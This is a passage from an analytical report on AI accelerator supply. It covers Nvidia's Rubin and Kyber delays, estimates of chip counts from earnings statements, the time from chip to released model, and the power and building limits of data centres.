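At 99.9% each, the figures rise to 93% and 87%. Engineers can replace a faulty part and test again, so a failed test more often delays a rack than ruins it. But the calculation explains how a designer with plenty of good chips can still deliver few working systems.

### Rubin's first year

Nvidia shipped Rubin on its official schedule. In February Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, promised that production shipments would begin in the second half of the year. In the middle of the year, amid rumours of design problems, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors* that the first shipments could come as early as July. That is consistent with the reports of a fall launch, because Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in its July quarter. On 17 November Nvidia reported its first quarter with production shipments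 of Rubin.

Less than two weeks later, the investment bank Nomura cut its forecast of how many Rubin and planned Rubin Ultra chips would be available in 2026 by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura blamed poor yields of HBM4 memory, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling denser racks. SK hynix had called its own HBM4 yields "fairly stable" in October. Both accounts could be right if another memory maker had the poor yields, or if SK hynix's yields were stable but low.

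So Rubin was both on time and in short supply. The promised date was for the first production units, and Nvidia met it with three months' worth of sales. If Nomura's new figure is correct, anyone who assumed 2 million chips by December because the launch was on schedule would have overestimated by nearly a quarter.

Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for NVL72 racks much less, from 62,000 to 60,000. Most of these racks must contain Blackwell, because 1.63 million Rubin chips, at 72 per rack, would fill only about 22,600. The missing 390,000 Rubin chips would have filled about 5,400 racks, yet Nomura removed only 2,000. More Blackwell racks may have made up part of the difference. Nomura also counts chip supply and rack shipments separately, so some of the missing chips might not have reached finished racks until 2027 anyway.

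Nomura raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, increasing the two-year total from 128,000 to 135,000. Because the total also rose, racks delayed from 2026 can explain only part of the 2027 increase. Nomura attributes much of the increase to expected demand from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and from smaller AI cloud companies. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, adds that those buyers still need power, buildings and finance before their plans become orders. The delayed racks are therefore better evidence about supply in early 2027 than the whole increase.

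In the same report, Nomura expects TSMC to have enough CoWoS packaging capacity for about 2 million wafers in 2027 but to process only 1.81 million, because memory, ordinary processors, circuit boards and the substrates under the chips will be in short supply. For 2028, it expects capacity for 2.6 million wafers and output of 2.34 million. In both years, these shortages would remove about a tenth of the output that packaging alone would allow.

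### Kyber and its circuit board

Nvidia's next large rack, Kyber, had problems much earlier in its development. It was designed to hold 144 Rubin Ultra accelerators and planned for 2027. Huang showed part of it at Nvidia's conference in March 2026, but in early July the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a large circuit board that connects the computing trays to the switches behind them.

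This board replaces more than 20,000 cables. According to trade analyses that Tom's Hardware cites, manufacturers laminate three 26-layer sections into a 78-layer board of nearly a square metre, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres apart. Every signal between two accelerators in the rack passes through it. Engineers can replace a bad cable, but a fault deep inside the board may ruin all of it.

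SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had given up its substitute, two existing racks joined back to back, after large customers objected to running them as one machine. Nvidia had also dropped a four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the computing power. Without Kyber, the largest group of tightly linked accelerators would stay at its present size in 2027, which matters most for models too large to run efficiently on 72 accelerators.

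Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," and gave no more detail when Tom's Hardware asked. The statement could mean that Kyber was still due in 2027, or that Nvidia had already moved it to 2028 and was keeping to the new plan. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treated it as a denial of the delay. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Kress again said the roadmap was on track.

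None of these answers includes both a product and a quarter, so none of them refutes the report. SemiAnalysis's account is more useful for a forecast because it gives a specific part, a specific fault and a new shipment year, though Nvidia has not confirmed it. If Kyber arrives 12 months late, adding it to the six products above raises the average slip from one month to about two and a half, while the median stays at zero.

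Shares in Ibiden, a Japanese circuit-board maker whose largest customer is Nvidia, fell as much as 10% immediately after news of the delay, and Kingboard Laminates in Hong Kong fell 18%, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. Both stocks had risen enormously beforehand, and one fund manager attributed most of the fall to profit-taking. The falls are weak evidence of how much computing power Nvidia's customers will get.

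### Why a late product need not lower compute supply

The Decoder reported that Nvidia planned to make up for Kyber by selling more Rubin racks in the existing format. Cancelling the four-die chip doesn't necessarily reduce total computing power either. Two accelerators with two dies each use as many processor dies as one with four, so the same wafers can provide roughly the same number of operations per second if there is enough packaging, memory and rack equipment for the extra units.

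The effect of a delay on compute supply, the total computing power of accelerators sold or installed, is:

change in compute supply = added older chips + added chips from other designers − late chips

The computing power buyers lose to a shipment delay is that of the late chips minus that of any extra chips they get instead. Each amount is the number of chips multiplied by the power of one chip. Suppose 100,000 new accelerators slip into the next year, each twice as fast as the model it replaces. If the designer sells 100,000 more of the older model instead, buyers lose half the computing power they expected from the new one. If other designers also supply chips worth 50,000 of the older model, the loss falls to a quarter. Once the late chips arrive, buyers have lost only the use of that computing power during the delay.

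Nvidia's chip supply did not stall when Blackwell was delayed in 2024. In the quarter ended October 2024, when Nvidia had hoped to be increasing Blackwell shipments, it sold more than $10 billion of the H200, an improved Hopper chip, and its data-centre revenue rose 17% from the previous quarter. Revenue might have risen faster if Blackwell had been on time.

Buyers still want older chips in 2026. Observer reports that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper accelerators agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, and that rents for the B300 have risen by more than 60% since its introduction. A company whose Rubin order is late can therefore do useful work on older hardware. But older chips add to the total supply of compute only if they are newly made, because another customer would otherwise have used an existing chip.

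Tracking Rubin alone can miss large additions of computing power from other designers' chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, adding around 1 million H100-equivalents to the quarterly total, by Epoch AI's estimate, just as Rubin was starting to ship.

That increase was not a response to Rubin's shortage, because Broadcom had to start making the chips months earlier and Google had ordered them for its own reasons. If a product is delayed unexpectedly, rival designers can at first offer only chips already in production or in stock. Any extra wafers they start immediately will take about four months to become finished accelerators.

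How much other chip designers can make up for a delay also depends on its cause. Kyber's midplane is a part that only Nvidia needs, so a fault in it leaves memory and packaging free for other products. A shortage of HBM4 or of TSMC's packaging can hold back several designers at once, and Nomura gives both as reasons for the Rubin cut. Nvidia cannot meet demand, which has left room for Google, but Google is short of supply too, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*.

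How well a chip compares with those from other designers depends on the job. UBS analysts estimated that Google's Ironwood roughly matches Nvidia's GB300 system for inference but has only about half its performance in training, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare*. By their account, a model that takes 35 to 50 days to train on Nvidia's latest chips would take about three months on Google's TPUs. A laboratory whose software was written for Nvidia's chips also has to adapt that software before switching.

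The TPU's lower price partly makes up for its weaker training performance. UBS put a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000 and analysts generally put a Blackwell chip at $40,000 to $50,000, so two TPUs with the training performance of one Blackwell would cost $21,000 to $30,000. Outside customers would pay more than that, because the TPU price is what Broadcom charges and Google adds its own margin. Anthropic has still committed to more than a million TPUs and uses them mainly for training, according to SemiAnalysis.

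Substitution can also happen among one company's chips. In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the TPU 8i, which Broadcom helps to design, by about a million chips, or 20%. According to tradingcenter.it's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom*, Google would take more of the TPU 8t, a chip associated with the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, though Kuo didn't say how many more. Google has not confirmed the change. The 8t is built for large-scale training and the 8i mainly for inference, so if Kuo is right, Google could end up with more computing power suited to training despite the cut.

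## Estimating compute from earnings statements

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they have sold, but listed companies have to publish their revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough unit count, and multiplying the count by the speed of each chip gives computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out this calculation for Nvidia and AMD, with variants for companies that keep most of their chips. In its simplest form:

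H100-equivalents = sum over chip models of (chip revenue × model's share ÷ price × speed relative to an H100)

Speed here means the peak number of 8-bit operations per second listed on the chip's specification sheet. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely for training and inference.

### One Nvidia quarter

Nvidia's quarter ended 26 October 2025 is a good example because an estimate from its earnings can be checked independently against Jensen Huang's disclosure of the company's cumulative sales up to that month.

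Nvidia reported $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter, including $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking equipment, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The compute figure also includes some software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI assumes is between 1% and 5%. Subtracting 3% leaves $41.7 billion for hardware. Dividing the full $51.2 billion by chip prices would count about 23% too many chips.

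The next step is to split the $41.7 billion by chip model. Nvidia doesn't report this split consistently, so Epoch AI estimates the shares from remarks on earnings calls. In this quarter the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue, and the older B200 accounted for nearly all the rest. Sales of the H20, a weaker chip for China, were insignificant. Epoch AI's unit estimates for October imply that the Hopper chips (H100 and H200) brought in about 5% of the total.

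Prices are the weakest input because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 and a B300 costs $38,000 to $49,000, based on figures from analysts, the press and Nvidia's executives. The table uses values near the middle of these ranges.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
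| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 82,000 | 1 | 0.08 million |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 357,000 | 2.53 | 0.90 million |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,000 | 615,000 | 2.53 | 1.56 million |
| All | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | | 2.54 million |

Epoch AI's own estimates for July to September 2025 add up to about 2.37 million H100-equivalents. This total is a little lower because Nvidia's sales were growing and the calendar quarter began and ended almost four weeks before Nvidia's fiscal quarter.

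The total depends on uncertain inputs, such as the price of each chip. If a B300 sells for $38,000, the quarter's total is 2.75 million H100-equivalents, and if it sells for $49,000, the total is 2.35 million. Epoch AI therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with each input drawn from its plausible range, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For B300 sales in July to September, that range is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable in the dataset. Across all chip designers, Epoch AI says a typical range extends about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median.

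Huang's disclosure can be used to test Epoch AI's model. Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two dies in each accelerator separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell, so its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low.

Adding the tops of the published 90% ranges for every Blackwell chip in every quarter gives 2.97 million, just under Huang's number. Random errors would partly cancel over several quarters, so the same error probably recurs in each one. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that it may assign too much revenue to Hopper.

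### Google and Amazon

Google designs its TPUs and until recently sold none of them directly, so its accounts contain no TPU revenue to divide by a chip price. Epoch AI instead uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly 65% of it from custom accelerators and the rest from networking. Google accounted for around 90% of the accelerator revenue, or $12 billion.

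The price has to come from a cost model. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor dies, HBM, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom's margin is 50%, Google pays $10,000 for it, and $1 billion of revenue represents 100,000 chips. If the margin is 65%, the price is about $14,300 and the same revenue represents only 70,000. Epoch AI considers both margins plausible.

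Errors in the assumed mix of chip models can be larger still. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch AI concluded that Broadcom had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Broadcom's reported revenue had not changed, but the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Amazon doesn't publish quarterly revenue for its Trainium chips, so this method can't be used to count them. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead uses satellite images of two data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic, along with Amazon's statements about them, to estimate that the two sites held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. It assumes that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips deployed, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

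In February 2026 Amazon said that just over 1.4 million chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 1.1 million to match. The cut equals about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 5% of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, but a company's own count is still much better evidence than an assumed share.

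Amazon discloses only a running total for Trainium. Epoch AI spreads it over 2024 and 2025 using analysts' charts and an assumed growth rate, so a forecaster can't use the series to tell whether deliveries sped up in a particular quarter. The problem is less severe for AMD, which reports accelerators together with its server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the split for most quarters.

### Revenue is price times volume

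The most common mistake with earnings is to treat growth in revenue as growth in hardware. The two are related by:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + unit growth) × (1 + growth in revenue per unit)

Nomura forecasts that server revenue will rise 143% in 2027 and units 54%, which implies that revenue per unit will rise about 58% (2.43 / 1.54 ≈ 1.58). Revenue growth would therefore overstate growth in the number of servers. The rise per unit could come from more expensive parts, which add no computing power, or from more powerful servers, which do. The implied growth in computing power depends on which of these Nomura assumes.

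Memory makers' results currently need an even larger correction. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, or 4.28 times as large. If its shipments grew by 20%, the rate Micron had expected for the whole industry's DRAM in 2026, its average price would have risen to about 3.6 times its earlier level, and higher prices would explain most of the revenue growth. This estimate is rough because SK hynix also sells flash memory and its product mix changed during the year.

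Nvidia's revenue will soon need a similar correction for price changes. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has been absorbing higher component costs to keep the prices it agreed with customers, and that it plans new prices in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 February 2027. Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% that year. If it charged 15% more for the same chips, that revenue growth would mean a 52% increase in the volume of hardware.

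New chip generations usually work in the other direction, because they provide more computing power for each dollar. This gives a shortcut for forecasters who don't know the unit counts:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar (each as a multiple)

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The rate to use with reported revenue is the one before adjusting for inflation, which was 45%. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

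The average rate of improvement in performance per dollar can therefore mislead in any given year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 110% in the year to October 2026. The computing power it sold would have grown 2.1-fold with no improvement in performance per dollar, and about threefold at the average rate. The true figure is probably closer to 2.1, because Blackwell already dominated Nvidia's sales at the start of that year and Rubin made up less than a fifth of data-centre revenue at the end of it.

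A dollar of revenue also represents different amounts of computing power at different companies. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its supplier for TPUs, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's large margin. If Google moved $1 billion of spending from Nvidia to TPUs, total chip revenue would stay the same and compute supply would rise.

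### Memory and computing power grow at different rates

The mix of chips also affects forecasts that start from memory. A B300 has about twice as much HBM as an H200 and about 2.5 times the computing power. But it has about 100 gigabytes more HBM than a B200 and the same 8-bit speed.

| Chip | HBM in gigabytes | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 1,000 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | 12.5 |
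| H200 | 141 | 1 | 7.1 |
| B200 | About 190 | 2.53 | About 13 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.53 | 8.8 |

A forecaster who hears that HBM output will double needs to know which chips will use it before estimating the growth in computing power. Suppose all of the HBM goes into Nvidia accelerators. Computing power grows about 2.5-fold if customers are moving from the H200 to the B300 as output doubles, but only by about a third if they are moving from the B200 to the B300.

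Revenue rises in that second case too. At the prices above, each B300 brings in 16% more than a B200 but has no more 8-bit computing power. This result depends partly on the unit, however. Epoch AI's work on performance per dollar multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and its figures imply that the B300 has about one and a half times the computing power of the B200. Extra memory also makes a chip more useful for serving large models, and H100-equivalents don't measure this.

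### How far ahead each figure looks

An earnings report includes figures about the past and figures that extend several years into the future. The table orders the main ones roughly by how far ahead they apply. Most examples come from Nvidia's report of 17 November 2026.

| Figure | Period it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The quarter that has ended | $107.6 billion from data centres |
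| Guidance | Usually the quarter in progress | $130 billion in total, plus or minus 3% |
| Inventory | The next few quarters of sales | Intel's write-off of $361 million in 2025 |
| Purchase commitments | Up to several years | $390 billion for parts and manufacturing capacity |
| Capital spending | A year or more, when buyers publish plans | Google's rise from $52 billion in 2024 to over $90 billion in 2025 |

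Guidance is a company's own forecast, and recent results have tended to beat it. The next table compares guidance with results for Nvidia and TSMC in the second half of 2025. Nvidia's guidance is a single figure, plus or minus 2%, and TSMC's is a range.

| Company and quarter | Guidance | Result | Result compared with midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | 6% higher |
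| Nvidia, to January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | 5% higher |
| TSMC, July to September 2025 | $31.8–33.0 billion | $33.1 billion | 2% higher |
| TSMC, October to December 2025 | $32.2–33.4 billion | $33.7 billion | 3% higher |

All four results were above the top of the company's range. Companies have good reason to forecast cautiously because investors punish a miss more than they reward an accurate forecast. A forecaster can add about 5% to Nvidia's guidance, raising $130 billion to roughly $137 billion, but four quarters during a boom are weak evidence of what would happen in a downturn. A result that beats guidance by the usual amount also provides no new information about AI hardware, because anyone who knew the record would have expected it.

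News reports often compare results with analysts' expectations instead. Nvidia's $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026 was about 6% above the $108.9 billion that the market expected, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. That difference measures investors' surprise, so it can't be added to the guidance record.

Nvidia's guidance of $130 billion is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but Tom's Hardware notes that the new quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. The guidance excludes sales of data-centre compute to China.

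Broadcom's guidance needs further conversion because its AI chip revenue includes more than accelerators. The company expects $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the quarter after its August results, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. If accelerators made up 65% to 70% of that revenue, as in earlier years, they would account for $14 billion to $15 billion. That share may have changed, and Broadcom's accelerator revenue now includes chips for OpenAI and Meta as well as TPUs.

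A chip designer's inventory is an ambiguous signal because it rises both before a successful launch and when customers stop buying. A write-off can reveal weak demand, but only late. Intel missed its target of $500 million in sales of its Gaudi accelerators in 2024, then suggested that it could sell 200,000 to 250,000 of the next version in 2025. By the middle of that year it had written off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it reached even the new target. Export rules can also force a write-off. AMD's $800 million charge in 2025 was not evidence of weak demand, because it followed US restrictions on a chip AMD had designed for China.

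Purchase commitments are the most useful longer-range figure. Nvidia's rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of the October total falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later.

These purchase commitments are about as large as Nvidia's own growth forecast requires. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July, up 18% from the previous quarter. Adding the October result and the January guidance brings fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion, so the forecast growth of 75% would mean about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, which leaves $200 billion to $208 billion for the cost of what it sells.

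Nvidia's purchase commitments make the forecast more credible than a statement about strong demand would, because Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use. The commitments don't correspond exactly to one year's chip sales, since some parts bought in one year go into chips sold in the next. They can also grow because of prices. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements, and when memory prices rise, the same number of HBM stacks results in a larger commitment.

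Chip buyers report their capital spending, but the figure includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, so it works best as a check on other estimates. Google's capital spending grew by about 75% in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if Google's TPU purchases had grown at the same rate, they would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion, close to the figure Epoch AI got from Broadcom's revenue.

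Earnings statements can also show a limit on future orders. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once that happens, the companies have to fund further growth in spending by borrowing, issuing shares or drawing on cash reserves, and their purchases depend more on what lenders and investors will accept.

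### The growth of compute supply

Adding up the estimates for all designers gives the computing power sold each quarter. This total grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to Nvidia's H100 and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, by fitting a single trend to the whole period. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5-fold also averages about 3.3-fold, so the two estimates are largely consistent. The 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point for a forecast because it leaves out the surge of 2023. Over two years, quarterly sales would grow about 11-fold at the higher rate and about 6-fold at the lower one.

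The interval around the older estimate covers only how far the quarterly figures scatter around the trend line, not errors in the prices and shares behind them. An error that is proportionally the same in every quarter doesn't affect the growth rate. If Epoch AI's prices were always 15% too high, for example, it would underestimate every quarter by the same proportion. Errors that differ between chip generations can distort it. If Epoch AI has counted too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwells, as Huang's figures suggest, Nvidia's computing power grew somewhat faster between 2024 and 2025 than Epoch AI's series implies.

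Quarterly changes are harder to interpret than annual ones. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26% a quarter, so a 15% error in one quarter's estimate could hide more than half of that growth or greatly exaggerate it. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier is safer, because a year's growth is much larger than the likely error.

The total stock of computing power grows at a different rate from quarterly sales because it includes chips sold in earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Forecasts that mix the two rates will be wrong, particularly just after a surge, when recent sales are large compared with all earlier sales.

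Growth in quarterly sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between chip generations, because Epoch AI's data included no Rubin sales. Nvidia will report its first Rubin revenue for the quarter to October 2026. If growth stays below 2.5-fold once Rubin makes up most of Nvidia's sales, a lull will no longer be a good explanation.

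## Following chips to buyers, data centres and training runs

A chip designer can book a sale months before anyone uses the accelerator, and more months pass before a developer releases a model trained on it. This delay determines which models a given quarter's chip sales could affect.

### From component to released model

Epoch AI puts the time to shipment at 16 weeks from processor die and 8 weeks from packaging. Installation adds further time, which varies more. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to turn delivered hardware into paid service. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because some of Nvidia's sales are to server makers, Epoch AI considers delays of both one and two quarters between sale and operation.

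Grok 3 is an example of how long the remaining steps can take. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought 100,000 H100s online there at the start of September 2024. The work took 122 days, according to Junge's *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. xAI finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, in early January 2025. After about six weeks of further training and testing, it released Grok 3 in mid-February, about five and a half months after the chips came online.

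If the average chip shipped halfway through those 122 days, its memory went into the package in early May 2024 and its dies were made in mid-March. The model then followed the memory by about nine months and the dies by about eleven.

A forecaster who judged Grok 3's training run by the size of the site on release day would have overestimated the number of chips used. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025) put the cluster at 200,000 H100s, but *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that xAI had trained the model on 100,000. Epoch AI gives 17 February as the date the cluster reached 200,000, more than a month after pre-training ended.

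Models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips took longer to appear. The first production shipments came in the quarter to January 2025, but months later OpenAI was still releasing models trained on older hardware. These included the open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, which Nvidia says were trained on H100s. The table follows OpenAI's later models, using dates and hardware from Nvidia, Goldman (2026) and OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). GB200 is the Blackwell version that Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

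| Model | Release | Training hardware | Time since Blackwell's first production quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Hopper and GB200 | 11 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | GB200 only | 13 to 15 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | GB200, at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 15 to 18 months |

Other developers may have released Blackwell-trained models sooner. Much of OpenAI's delay came before training began. OpenAI said in July 2025 that Oracle had started delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September and 250,000 in late December. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, the December figure is about 100,000 GB200s, the size of the cluster that Nvidia says produced GPT-5.5. OpenAI released that model four months later.

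Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 differ mainly in the age of their chips. The H100 had been on sale for nearly two years when xAI filled Colossus 1, so xAI could get 100,000 quickly and knew how to run them. OpenAI had to wait for enough new-generation chips, which came in a new kind of rack. The next table adds up the steps. The low end comes from the quickest installation and Grok 3's training time, and the high end comes from GPT-5.5.

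| Starting point | Time to a released model |
|---|---|
| Accelerator starts work | 4 to 6 months |
| Accelerator ships | 7 to 18 months |
| Memory goes into the package | 9 to 20 months |
| TSMC makes the processor die | 11 to 22 months |

The low end applies to a chip already in mass production and the high end to a new generation. Rubin's first production quarter ended in October 2026. If Rubin follows Blackwell's timeline, OpenAI would release a model trained partly on Rubin around September 2027 and one trained on a 100,000-chip Rubin cluster around January 2028. Hyperscalers are installing Rubin racks in about half the time Blackwell racks took, so both releases could come earlier.

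Model release dates are becoming harder to match with hardware. GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, and Goldman says models increasingly change through small, continuous updates. Developers can use new chips to improve an existing model, so some of the chips' effect may appear before any model trained on them from scratch is released.

Developers also add delays of their own. Anthropic postponed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. Two weeks is short compared with a range of many months, but outsiders could mistake a longer safety delay for a hardware shortage.

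### Power, buildings and cooling

The largest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI, while an accelerator takes about four months to make. Companies therefore must start building long before they know exactly when the chips will arrive. If the building or its power supply is late, finished chips sit unused. xAI avoided much of the construction by moving into an empty Electrolux factory, which is partly why Colossus 1 took only four months.

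Power needs are easy to estimate roughly. In May 2026 Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of other equipment. At that rate, the 1.05 million accelerators that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2025 would need about 1.4 gigawatts. For comparison, all the data centres that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had a total of 1.9 gigawatts. The true need was probably higher than this estimate, because Blackwell chips draw more power than the Hopper chips that filled much of Colossus 1.

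SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names chip manufacturing, data-centre infrastructure and power generation as the main constraints on AI's growth. It notes that US electricity generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025. SpaceX has a commercial reason to stress the limits of the grid, because it hopes to put data centres in orbit. But OpenAI, which is building its data centres on the ground, also says a site needs power and transmission, as well as land, permits, skilled workers and local support.

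Cooling has to be ready too, because a hall with power still can't run liquid-cooled racks without working pumps and pipes. At Abilene, water circulates through sealed pipes, and each building needs about two Olympic swimming pools of water for the first fill.

Operators open large sites one building at a time, so capacity rises in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's capacity stayed at about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 to late March 2026, then reached 510,000 by late May. Oracle was probably filling the next buildings during the first quarter, so the lack of growth didn't necessarily mean that deliveries had stopped.

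Epoch AI tracks which data centre has the most computing power. The largest data centre's computing power has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta have also ranked first. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2.

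The record for power has doubled only every ten months. Converting both to yearly growth separates the effect of bigger sites from that of better chips:

computing power: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold a year

electrical power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year

computing power per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4-fold a year

Most of the growth has come from supplying more electricity. If sites stopped getting more power, better chips alone would raise the record by about 40% a year.

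The sites that Epoch AI had identified by June 2026 would not keep up with the trend. Extending the seven-month doubling gives about 5.2 million H100-equivalents for January 2028, but the largest site projected for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. The gap could be an early sign of a slowdown, or it could reflect sites and expansions that nobody had announced, since a company that reuses an existing building, as xAI did, can finish a site in months.

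The largest site limits the computing power a developer can use for a training run in one place, but a run doesn't have to use all of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). A hundred thousand Blackwell GPUs amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the largest site's capacity in May 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next, which would be about a million H100-equivalents if they are Blackwells.

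Large supply deals also add computing power gradually. When Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to buy up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, it expected "meaningful compute in the next three months" but less than 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. Its separate 5-gigawatt deal with Google and Broadcom starts to deliver only in 2027. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (Hutcheson, 2026) reports that the lenders behind some of Anthropic's TPU racks will release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as systems arrive. A forecaster should spread a deal's capacity over its delivery schedule rather than count it all on the day of signing.

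### Who gets the chips

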